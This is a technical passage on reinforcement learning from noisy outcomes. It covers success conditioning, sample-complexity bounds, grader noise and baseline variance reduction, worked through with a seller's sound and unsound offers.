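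The method works when there is no luck in the environment, because an action that once led to a high return will do so again. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) gives a full proof for this case. It also notes that Schmidhuber's 2019 paper, one of the first on the idea, already used expected returns instead of actual ones for environments with randomness.

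Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure how little luck is tolerable. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, $\alpha$ the share of recorded episodes that reach the target, and $H$ the number of steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Ambitious targets are therefore risky even when luck is rare, because few episodes reach them and those that do are likely to be lucky. For the safe option and the gamble, with payments divided by 5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The bound is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

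### When success is pass or fail

The seller's problem is different because each offer either sells or doesn't. In a typical 100 episodes, a policy that makes the sound and unsound offers equally often gets 30 sales from the sound offer and 25 from the unsound one. If the trainer keeps only the sales and trains the policy to copy them, the sound offer's share rises slightly, from 50% to 54.5% (30/55).

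Copying works here because the average of a pass/fail reward is the chance of passing. The numerator in the formula above is then the expected return $Q(s,a)$, and the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $V$ and $A$ are its value and advantage. Every action with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every action with a negative one becomes less likely. Russo calls this *success conditioning* and proves that the exact version never lowers the success rate, in episodes of any length.

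He also proves that the size of the improvement depends on what he calls *action-influence*, which is the spread in $Q$ across the policy's own choices, divided by their average $Q$ and then squared. For the seller, it is $(0.05/0.55)^2$, or about 0.8%, and the success rate rises by exactly this proportion, from 55% to about 55.5%. When the options' success rates are closer, the method has little effect. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round of copying closes only 1% of the distance between the starting policy and the best one.

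Action-influence also equals the size of the change in the policy, measured by the average squared relative change in each action's probability. Russo therefore suggests predicting the improvement by comparing the old and new models' probabilities, which requires no new outcomes. But the equality holds for exact success conditioning, and a small batch can also change the policy by chance. Forty of the seller's offers produce about 22 sales. With 22 sales, there is a 26% chance that most of them came from the unsound offer. In that case, copying them would move the policy the wrong way.

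Success conditioning is closely related to REINFORCE. With a pass/fail reward and no baseline, both methods ignore failed episodes. Russo shows that if the trainer also collects new episodes after every gradient step, copying successes moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, though the step size may differ. The two methods differ when returns can take more than two values. In 100 episodes with the safe option and the gamble, REINFORCE gives each of the 50 safe episodes a weight of 1 and each of the 5 winning gambles a weight of 5, so it favors the safe option by a total weight of 50 to 25. A filter that keeps only returns of 5 favors the gamble, because it keeps the 5 winning gambles and discards every safe episode.

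### Where to draw the line

Many filters turn a score into pass or fail by setting a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can reverse the lesson. Starting again from a policy that picks the safe option half the time, one round of exact copying has these results:

| Episodes copied | Safe option's new share | New average return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.75 |
| Any that paid something | 91% | 0.95 |
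| Top 10%, ties broken at random | 50% | 0.75 |
| Only those that paid 5 | 0% | 0.50 |
| All, weighted by return | 67% | 0.83 |

The last row is the general form of success conditioning. Russo gets the same result by randomly labeling each episode pass or fail, with the probability of a pass proportional to the episode's return. Here an episode with a return of 5 always passes, and one with a return of 1 passes one time in five. Maximizing the chance of passing is then the same as maximizing expected return, so the guarantee against getting worse still holds.

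Any other criterion is a substitute for the real objective. In a single decision, Russo's formula for its effect is

$$\frac{\text{gain from the substitute}}{\text{gain from the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A),$$

where $\tilde I$ and $\tilde A$ are the action-influence and advantage under the substitute. A substitute can therefore speed up learning by separating the options more sharply, provided it ranks them in roughly the right order. Copying every episode that paid something gives 2.5 times the faithful gain. Copying only the 5s separates the options even more sharply, but the correlation is −1, so the result is a loss three times as large as the faithful gain.

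A low cutoff can also favor the worse option. If the gamble paid 5 three times in ten, it would average 1.5 and be the better choice, but copying every episode that paid something would raise the safe option's share to 77%.

Russo runs a larger test with 100 options. One averages 0.9 with steady results, while the other 99 average 0.5 and tend to land near 0 or 1. Moderately high cutoffs improve the policy much more than the faithful label does. Very high cutoffs make it worse than the starting policy, because the volatile options clear them more often than the steady one.

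The same thing can happen with the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 from the first section, for events with a 70% chance of happening. The honest forecast of 0.70 never scores above −0.09, so if a trainer keeps only forecasts that score above −0.05, all of them will be overconfident forecasts of events that happened, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

### Copying round after round

One round of copying rarely reaches the best policy, even with pass/fail results. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good option succeeds 90% of the time and the bad option 10% of the time, but the recorded policy picks the good option only 10% of the time and the bad one 90% of the time. Both options therefore produce the same number of successes, and a new policy that copies the successes picks each option half the time. The only alternative is to copy the failures, which gives a worse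 policy.

Repeating the process with new episodes solves this problem. Each round multiplies the odds of the good option by the ratio of the success rates, which is nine here, so its share rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then almost 99%. For the seller the ratio is only 1.2, so raising the sound offer's share from 50% to 90% takes about 12 rounds.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes, so copying can't teach a language model an argument it never produces. For single decisions, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. For longer problems with discounted rewards, the bound on the number of rounds is a power of the accuracy, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large.

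These results assume that the trainer knows every action's expected return exactly. Brun and Sun leave open how many sampled episodes are enough. When batches are small, an option may also have no successes in one of them. If the new policy copies the winners exactly, that option's probability drops to zero, and later rounds can't bring it back.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on a target can reliably achieve it only if knowing the target gives no extra information about what the environment will do. A return of 5 doesn't meet this condition, because every gamble that returned 5 was a win, while only 10% of all gambles win. A policy that gambles to get a return of 5 will still win only 10% of the time.

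Their fix, ESPER, first sorts episodes into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second tries to predict the environment's next state from them. Training rewards the first network for clusters that reveal the agent's actions and penalizes it for clusters that improve the second network's predictions. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains a policy conditioned on that average instead of the episode's own return. With the safe option and the gamble, the ideal clusters are the two choices, with averages of 1 and 0.5, so a policy conditioned on the highest average chooses the safe option.

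ESPER reached the maximum return of 1 in the gambling environment. Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also solved it, so clustering isn't the only way to avoid this error. In 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 70% for Conservative Q-Learning and 57% for Decision Transformer.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) replaces the clusters with a learned code $z$ that summarizes the rest of the episode. The code should help predict the agent's actions but contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already provide. To act, the system samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals this estimate if the fitting is perfect and the recorded episodes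 follow the same odds as the environment. In their tests with 1,000 samples on pass/fail choices like the 90% and 10% options, filtered imitation and return conditioning favored neither option, while their method came close to the best possible result.

They also found an error in Paster and colleagues' theorem. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices in a row, and one cluster contains the episodes "yes, yes" and "no, no". A policy that sees only the current step learns to choose yes half the time at each step, so half its episodes are "yes, no" or "no, yes", which were never in the cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy that remembers the whole episode. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the reward itself. In a sale, the luck is in the reward unless the trainer records the buyer's answer as a new state.

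Both fixes depend on learning which events are due to chance. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail where the environment is hard to predict, and that its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it happens to find. Yang and colleagues say their method still can't combine the good parts of different mediocre episodes into a better one.

Even with perfect clusters, the averages come from a limited number of episodes. If the data contain only ten gambles, there is a 7% chance that three or more of them won, which would make the gamble look better than the safe option. Unlike the original error, this error becomes less likely as the data grow.

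## How many outcomes it takes to tell a good decision from a lucky one

Before training on uncertain results, a trainer can estimate how many results it will take to tell the better decision from the worse one. The estimate depends on how much individual results vary, how large the gap between the two decisions is, and how often the trainer can accept picking the wrong one. The gap matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of results needed.

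### A calculation to do before training

Suppose the seller tries each offer on $n$ buyers and keeps the one that sells more. The difference between the two average results is $\Delta$ on average, where $\Delta$ is the gap. Its variance is $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/n$, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of a single result from each offer. The seller chooses wrongly if luck pushes this difference below zero. Unless $n$ is small, the difference follows a bell curve closely, so the chance of a wrong choice is 5% when $\Delta$ equals 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for $n$ gives

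$$n = 1.645^2\;\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A pass/fail result with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for the 60% offer and 0.25 for the 50% offer, so the seller needs $2.706 \times 0.49/0.01$, or about 133 buyers per offer. If the worse offer sold 58% of the time, the gap would be a fifth as large and the seller would need about 25 times as many buyers, or about 3,300 per offer.

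| Success rates | Trials per option, 10% error | 5% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 81 | 133 | 265 |
| 60% and 58% | 2,000 | 3,300 | 6,500 |
| 60% and 59% | 7,900 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| 99% and 98% | 480 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.5% and 0.4% | 15,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |

Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1% only doubles the number of trials needed. The number also depends on variance. Telling a 99% success rate from a 98% one takes a sixteenth as many trials as telling 60% from 59%, because results vary less when nearly all of them are successes. In the last row the variance is smaller still, but the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point.

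These figures assume that the learner uses its data well, which policy gradient may not do. For the two-option test by Baudry and colleagues, this calculation gives about 540 trials per option for a 5% error. Some of their policy-gradient runs still did worse than random after 20,000 episodes.

### Why no algorithm can avoid this

A cleverer algorithm can't escape the squared gap, because two worlds with nearly the same odds produce nearly the same data. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), proves this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$. The proof measures the difference between the two worlds by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are in one world than in the other. It has three steps:

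1. A single flip has a divergence of at most $2\epsilon^2$.
2. Divergences of independent flips add up, so $n$ flips have at most $2n\epsilon^2$.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, if an event has probability $P$ in one world and $Q$ in the other, then $2(P-Q)^2$ is at most the divergence. Therefore $|P-Q| \le \epsilon\sqrt{n}$.

The proof covers every rule the learner might use, because the event can be "the learner concludes that the coin is biased" under any of them. A rule that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the coin is biased, must reach that conclusion 98 percentage points more often when the coin is biased, which requires a number of flips proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

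In the seller's case, the two worlds have the same two success rates but swap which offer has which. Trying each offer once adds about 0.0405 to the divergence between the worlds. After 20 tries of each, a rule's chance of choosing the first offer can differ by at most 64 percentage points between the worlds. To be right 95% of the time in both, the seller must choose the first offer 95% of the time in one world and 5% of the time in the other. That 90-point difference requires at least 40 tries of each offer.

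Pinsker's inequality is loose when the allowed error is small. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) uses a sharper inequality that also covers learners who choose which option to try next and when to stop as they go. It raises the seller's minimum from 40 to an average of about 65 tries per offer. This minimum is for a seller who knows that the rates are 60% and 50%, but not which offer has which, and who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the same seller has to fix the number of tries in advance, they need the 133 per offer shown in the table.

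Most trainers don't know the rates. If they want at most a 5% error whatever the gap turns out to be, the requirement is higher. For two options with bell-shaped results, a common variance $\sigma^2$ and an allowed error $\delta$, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the average total number of trials is at least

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

The bound generally takes the form of the variance divided by the squared gap, times the logarithm of one over the allowed error. For pass/fail results, it gives about 210 tries per offer when the two offers succeed 60% and 50% of the time. For results that follow a bell curve, a stopping rule Robbins published in 1970 gets arbitrarily close to the bound as the allowed error shrinks.

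More options require more trials, because results from one option give no information about another unless the two are related. Slivkins considers $K$ coins, one of which may be slightly better than the rest. With too few flips, at least a third of the coins are rarely flipped, and the learner is unlikely to name any of them as the best. If one of those coins were the better one, the data would look almost the same, and the learner would probably miss it. The total number of flips must therefore grow in proportion to $K/\epsilon^2$. If one of ten offers sells 60% of the time and the others 50%, finding the best one with a 5% chance of error takes at least 1,040 tries on average, according to a bound by Kaufmann and colleagues.

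The total also grows in proportion to the number of situations. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to the number of situations times the number of actions, divided by the square of the acceptable loss. The length of the episode adds a further factor. They also show that natural policy gradient can match this limit up to logarithmic factors. But their version samples every action in every situation in each round, which keeps it from abandoning an option too early. A seller who can't choose which buyers turn up can't do this. With 1,000 kinds of buyer and nothing in common between them, the seller would need to try each of the two offers 133 times on each kind, or 266,000 sales attempts in all.

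### Payoffs that most learners never see

Options with rare, large payoffs are harder to evaluate because a moderate sample may not contain any of those payoffs. Suppose one option always pays 1, while another pays 300 one time in 200 and otherwise nothing. The second option is better because it pays 1.5 on average. If many learners each try it 100 times, about 61% ($0.995^{100}$) will never get the payoff. They will estimate its value at zero and choose the sure 1. The other 39% will choose correctly, but their estimates will be 3 or higher, at least twice the true value.

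After 600 tries, only 5% of learners have never seen a payoff. But a learner who has seen one estimates the average at 0.5, and one who has seen two estimates it at exactly 1, which ties with the other option. If learners break ties at random, about 31% still choose the worse option. Reducing this to 5% takes roughly 4,800 tries. Rare losses are just as hard to detect. If an option usually earns a little more but loses heavily one time in 200, there is a 61% chance of seeing no loss in 100 tries.

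Lu, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification*, account for this risk with a second term in the bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the worst-case number of trials for each option is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}+\frac{1}{\Delta}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and they give an algorithm that comes close to it. To see why the $1/\Delta$ is there, imagine an option that has paid exactly the same small amount every time. Its measured variance is zero, so the first term suggests that a few trials are enough. But the option might also pay 1 with probability $\Delta$, which would raise its average by almost $\Delta$. A learner needs about $1/\Delta$ tries to see such a payoff once, and about $3/\Delta$ to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

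The measured variance is therefore unreliable when the trainer most needs it. In the example above, 61% of learners would measure zero variance for the option that varies most. To use the formula safely, the trainer needs a rough idea, from a source other than the sampled outcomes, of how large a rare payoff or loss could be.

### How much one outcome can teach

Information theory gives another way to count the outcomes needed. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and less when the result is easier to guess. It carries 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and about 0.05 bits at one in 200.

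John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) bounds how much a policy gradient method can learn from one episode. Given the current policy, the gradient of the log-probability in a REINFORCE update depends only on what the model did, so only the advantage estimate carries information about which behavior earns reward. If that estimate can take $B$ different values, one episode supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of how many parameters the update changes. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each can supply at most about 320,000 bits if each attempt is graded only pass or fail. Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients because an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could get more from each episode.

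In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a language model can learn about 3 bits per token from ordinary text late in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But a pass/fail task with 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and one with a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. A graded score raises this limit, though Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from one. A finer score doesn't help with forecasts, because once the model has stated its probability, the Brier score can take only two values. One settled question therefore still supplies at most one bit.

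Despite these limits, reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that the few bits in the reward are enough because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in text is irrelevant to it. They are enough when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behavior, but would not be enough to learn a language from scratch.

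*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a small change can be enough. Using reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with seven billion parameters raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83%. The paper explains that a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, but across many scored attempts, the features that lead to success keep occurring with high rewards, and the effects of the others cancel out. It also mentions that this family of models may have seen similar problems before, which would make the necessary change unusually small.

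Most of the information in a sale's outcome reflects luck, unlike the result of a mathematics problem. Suppose the seller thinks each offer is equally likely to be the one that succeeds 60% of the time. The result of one sales attempt then carries about 0.99 bits, but only 0.007 of them concern which offer is better. The rest reflects that particular buyer's decision. If the offers succeed 60% and 58% of the time, the useful part falls to about 0.0003 bits. Even if no information were wasted, learning 208 bits at 0.007 bits per outcome would take more than 28,000 outcomes. Millidge's argument therefore applies much better to checkable tasks than to sales or elections.

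### More episodes or cleaner rewards

A trainer with a fixed budget can often choose between many cheap, noisy scores and fewer accurate ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyze this choice for REINFORCE. They assume that each observed reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with a mean of zero and variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. The gradient estimate is then still unbiased. If $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each and $\gamma$ the discount factor on later rewards, its variance satisfies

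$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2\, H\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $W^2$ is the average, over episodes, of the largest squared gradient of the log-probability at any step. For an episode with one decision, the added term is simply $\sigma_\eta^2 W^2/K$. Four times as many episodes reduce it as much as halving the standard deviation of the noise.

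Now let $c$ be the cost of scoring one episode, and suppose that the noise variance $\sigma_\eta^2(c)$ depends on how much the trainer spends. A budget of $B$ pays for $K = B/c$ episodes, so the added term is proportional to $c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c)/B$. The best price per score is the one that minimizes $c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c)$. Timor and colleagues work through three cases:

- If the variance falls as $1/c^p$, the trainer should buy the most accurate scores when $p$ is above 1 and the cheapest when it is below 1.
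- If the variance falls in a straight line to zero at some affordable price, either extreme is best and a medium-quality score is the worst choice.
- If some noise remains at any price and the rest falls as $1/c$, the cheapest scores are best.

Averaging several independent graders is the borderline case, $p = 1$. Four graders require four times the resources of one and reduce the variance to a quarter, so the added term stays the same.

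However, this rule leaves out the cost of producing the episode and the variance that would remain with perfect scores. Both can change the answer. Let $g$ be the cost of running an episode and $v$ the remaining variance, measured in the same units as the noise. The trainer should then minimize $(g+c)(v+\sigma_\eta^2(c))$. If the noise variance is $A/c$, the minimum is at

$$c^* = \sqrt{gA/v}.$$

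Suppose an episode costs \$4 to run, each grader costs \$1 and adds noise with variance 1, and the remaining variance is 0.25. The best choice is four graders per episode. With \$1,000, the trainer can run 125 episodes with four graders each, which gives the average score a variance of 0.004, or 200 episodes with one grader each, which gives a variance of 0.00625. If episodes cost nothing to run, one grader per episode is best.

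Sales and elections resemble the third case, because better record-keeping can't remove the luck in a buyer's decision. A trainer can reduce the effect of that luck only by collecting more outcomes or by replacing the outcome with a different signal, such as a model's estimate of the chance of a sale. The estimate may be much less noisy, but it can also be systematically wrong. Timor and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the gradient is then its variance divided by $K$, plus a bias term that doesn't shrink as the trainer adds episodes.

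A model's bias matters only if it differs between actions. Overestimating both offers' success rates by ten points doesn't change which one looks better, but rating the 60% offer at 56% and the 50% offer at 58% will lead training to favor the worse offer. An imperfect model can still be useful when outcomes are scarce. If it misjudges the gap between the offers by five points, its squared error is 0.0025. An estimate from $n$ real sales attempts per offer has a variance of $0.49/n$, so it becomes more accurate than the model after about 200 attempts per offer.

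### When the bounds are too pessimistic

The bounds above count every wrong choice equally, even when it does little harm. A seller with 20,000 buyers can't reliably tell an offer that 60% accept from one that 59% accept, since that would take 26,000 buyers. But making the worse offer to all 20,000 would lose only 200 of 12,000 sales. Slivkins shows that with $K$ options and $T$ outcomes, the most damaging gap is around $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.01 here, because larger gaps are easier to detect and smaller ones lose fewer sales.

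Testing takes the most trials when the options have nothing in common. Suppose an advertisement has five features that the seller can include or leave out, which makes 32 possible versions. Testing each version separately, at about 130 trials each, would take more than 4,000 trials. Now suppose that each feature changes the chance of a sale by ten percentage points, whatever the other features are. If the seller chooses the features at random for each buyer, about half the buyers see any given feature. About 270 trials are then enough to test all five features at once, with a 5% chance of error for each.

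This is an example of linear structure, one of several kinds that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes. With linear rewards, the learner can draw conclusions about options very different from those it has tried, and the number of trials it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of options. The weaker assumption that similar options have similar average rewards only supports conclusions about close neighbors. A neural network's shared weights also let it apply what it learns in one situation to others, and without this it could not learn from one-time decisions. But if the assumed structure is wrong, for instance because a joke helps one advertisement and ruins another, the learner can become confident in the wrong choice.

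Prior knowledge also reduces the number of outcomes needed. A seller who starts with even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs evidence that favors one offer by 19 to 1. If pretraining has already given the model justified odds of 9 to 1 for the sound offer, the results only need to supply a factor of about 2.1. This is a quarter as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale so that independent pieces of evidence add up. If the model instead starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the unsound offer, the results must supply a factor of 171, which is about 75% more evidence than it would need from even odds.

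## What a baseline removes and what it leaves

The easiest way to learn more from each outcome is to subtract a good baseline from the return. For the seller, this more than halves the number of sales attempts needed. An ordinary baseline can't reduce that number further, because it depends only on what the seller knew before making the offer, and the remaining noise comes from what the buyer does afterwards.

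### Three sources of noise

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a gradient estimate $g$ into three parts. For a situation $x$ and an action $a$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid x]\big)}_{\text{situations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\mathbb{E}[g \mid x,a])\big]}_{\text{choices}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,a}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid x,a)\big]}_{\text{what follows}}.$$

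The first part exists because a batch contains only some of the possible situations. The second exists because the policy picks one action at random in each situation, and the third because each action leads to only one of many possible results. With a single decision, the third part is pure luck. In longer episodes, it also includes the effects of the policy's later choices.

A baseline that depends only on the situation changes only the second part. For a given situation and action, subtracting the baseline shifts every possible update by the same amount, so their spread doesn't change.

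When the seller is equally likely to make a sound or an unsound offer, each estimate is $R-b$ multiplied by +0.5 after a sound offer or by −0.5 after an unsound one. The estimates average 0.025, and their variance splits as follows.

| Part of the variance | No baseline | Baseline of 0.55 | Baseline of 0.55, expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of offer | 0.0756 | 0 | 0 |
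| Luck after the choice | 0.0613 | 0.0613 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of one estimate | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last column uses the offer's success rate in place of the actual result. The estimate is then 0.025 after either kind of offer (0.05 × 0.5 after a sound one and −0.05 × −0.5 after an unsound one), so all the variation that remained after subtracting the baseline came from luck.

For the average update over a batch to point the right way 95% of the time, the seller needs about 590 episodes without the baseline and 265 with it. The second figure is the same as the 133 buyers per offer in the last section. The baseline makes policy gradient as efficient as a direct comparison of the two offers, but no more efficient. (Baselines can also change where a run ends up, as Chung and colleagues showed, but this section is only about noise.)

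The situations part is zero here because the example has only one situation. It is often small even when there are many situations. If the odds are reversed for one buyer in ten, the gradient is −0.025 for that buyer and +0.025 for the others, which adds only about 0.0002 to the variance. Tucker and colleagues also found this part small when they trained a simulated humanoid robot.

A baseline that varies with the situation can remove more variance than a single baseline. Suppose that half the buyers are keen and accept the two offers 80% and 70% of the time, while the reluctant half accept them 40% and 30% of the time. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. A seller who can tell the buyers apart can use a baseline of 0.75 for the keen ones and 0.35 for the reluctant ones, which lowers the variance from 0.0613 to 0.0513. That difference of 0.01 looked like luck only because every buyer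 had the same baseline. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms, adding the buyer's type to the state moves this part of the return from luck to the starting value.

### Average, minimum-variance and learned baselines

The simplest baseline is the average return. It is usually close to the best possible one but not identical to it. Write $s$ for the gradient of the log-probability. Because the baseline doesn't change the average of $g$, minimizing the variance means minimizing $\mathbb{E}[\lVert s\rVert^2 (R-b)^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

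$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}.$$

This baseline is a weighted average of returns in which actions with larger gradients count for more. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that it equals the plain average if returns are uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the long-term average reward is also the best constant baseline for a long-running process, in the limit where the gradient estimate has no bias.

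When the seller's policy makes each offer half the time, the average-return baseline and the minimum-variance baseline are equal. When it makes the sound offer 90% of the time, the average return is 0.59 and the minimum-variance baseline is 0.51, because the rarer offer has the larger gradient. The choice of baseline still hardly matters, because luck contributes a variance of 0.0224 under both. The choice of offer contributes 0.0006 under the average-return baseline and nothing under the minimum-variance baseline.

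For a language model, computing $b^*$ exactly would require the size of the gradient for every reply. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use the reply's length instead. They assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular and similar in size, so the squared size of a reply's gradient grows in proportion to its length. If a 1,000-token reply earns 1 and a 3,000-token reply earns 0, the baseline is the length-weighted average, 0.25, rather than the plain average, 0.5.

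The baseline in GRPO, a standard algorithm, is the plain average reward of several replies to the same prompt. In a comparison on three sets of mathematics problems, the new method's accuracy was 95.3% against GRPO's 95.1% on the first, 68.5% against 68.0% on the second, and 50.0% against 50.2% on the third. These differences are small, and the baseline may not explain all of them because GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards.

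A *learned value model* is a network that predicts the return given the situation. It can distinguish keen buyers from reluctant ones, or easy questions from hard ones, which a single average can't. But its errors add noise. For the seller at even odds, a prediction off by $\delta$ adds $0.25\,\delta^2$ to the variance, so an error of 0.2 adds 0.01 and cancels the benefit of telling the two kinds of buyer apart. A baseline is worse than none if it is further from $b^*$ than zero is. For example, if a forecaster's scores average about −0.21, a value model that predicts −0.5 is worse than no baseline.

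Tucker and colleagues found that, with the humanoid robot, learned value models left much more variance than accurate values would have, partly because most of these models did not include the time remaining in the episode. Adding this information improved learning. They also examined baselines that depend on the action as well, which need an extra correction term to remain unbiased. Earlier papers had reported that these baselines greatly reduced variance, but Tucker and colleagues found no significant reduction in their tests and traced the earlier gains to code details that made the updates biased. Even a perfect baseline of this kind removes only the variance from the choice of action, which was already small compared with the variance from what followed it.

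A poor value model adds noise but no bias, as long as the trainer uses the full return. It can bias the update if its predictions also replace some of the later rewards, as they do in multi-step advantage estimation, or if it trains on an episode's result before supplying the baseline for that episode. Suppose the model has partly memorized the results, and its prediction moves 80% of the way from 0.55 to whatever happened. Then $R-b$ is only a fifth of its proper size, and the average update falls from 0.025 to 0.005. Such memorization is a particular risk for a large network that trains repeatedly on a few outcomes.

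### Chance events the decision did not influence

A baseline can reach some of the luck if it uses information from after the decision. In the proof that a baseline adds no bias, the baseline must not vary with the action, but nothing requires the trainer to know it in advance. It can therefore include a later event $z$ if $z$ is independent of the action, given the situation:

$$P(a \mid x, z) = \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

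In words, learning $z$ should not help someone who knows the situation guess which action the policy took. If this holds, the probabilities of the actions are the same for every $z$, so the same proof works and the baseline $b(x,z)$ adds no bias.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proved this for problems in which an outside process affects the rewards. In its main example, jobs of random sizes arrive at random times and the policy assigns each to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. The policy doesn't influence which jobs arrive, so the baseline can depend on the whole sequence of arrivals, including those after the decision. With this *input-dependent baseline*, gradient variance was 50 times lower than with a standard value model, and the resulting policy earned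 33% more reward in tests.

To learn such a baseline, Mao and colleagues ran the policy several times on the same sequence of arrivals, which requires a simulator or a recording that can be replayed. They fitted the baseline on half of these runs and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. This prevents a run's own result from entering its baseline.

Likewise, if a buyer's purchases before the offer show that the buyer was keen, the seller can use the baseline of 0.75 even if the seller learns of them only after the sale. The variance is again 0.0513.

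A baseline that uses information the offer influenced can reverse the lesson. Suppose that 90% of buyers click through to the product page after the sound offer and two-thirds of those buy. After the unsound offer, only 60% click, but five-sixths of those buy. The success rates are still 60% and 50%. Suppose the seller treats the click as a chance event and uses separate baselines for buyers who clicked and buyers who didn't. The baseline for those who clicked is 73%. They buy 67% of the time after the sound offer, which is below the baseline, and 83% of the time after the unsound offer, which is above it. Buyers who don't click never buy, so their baseline is zero and they produce no update.

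The average update is −0.03, toward the unsound offer, but the true gradient is +0.025. The sound offer is better because it gets more clicks, and this baseline subtracts that benefit, an error that more data can't correct.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) corrects this bias by multiplying the baseline by $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)/P(a \mid x,z)$. Among buyers who clicked, 60% had received the sound offer, so its baseline becomes 0.73 × 0.5/0.6, or 0.61, and the baseline for the unsound offer becomes 0.73 × 0.5/0.4, or 0.92. The average update returns to +0.025. However, the correction requires an accurate estimate of $P(a \mid x,z)$, and the ratio can add noise.

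Their main method instead learns which later information is safe to use. One network summarizes the whole episode to help predict the return. A second network predicts the action from that summary, and training penalizes the first network when the summary makes the action easier to predict. If the summary is truly independent of the action, the gradient is unbiased and the average squared advantage estimate is no larger than with an ordinary value baseline.

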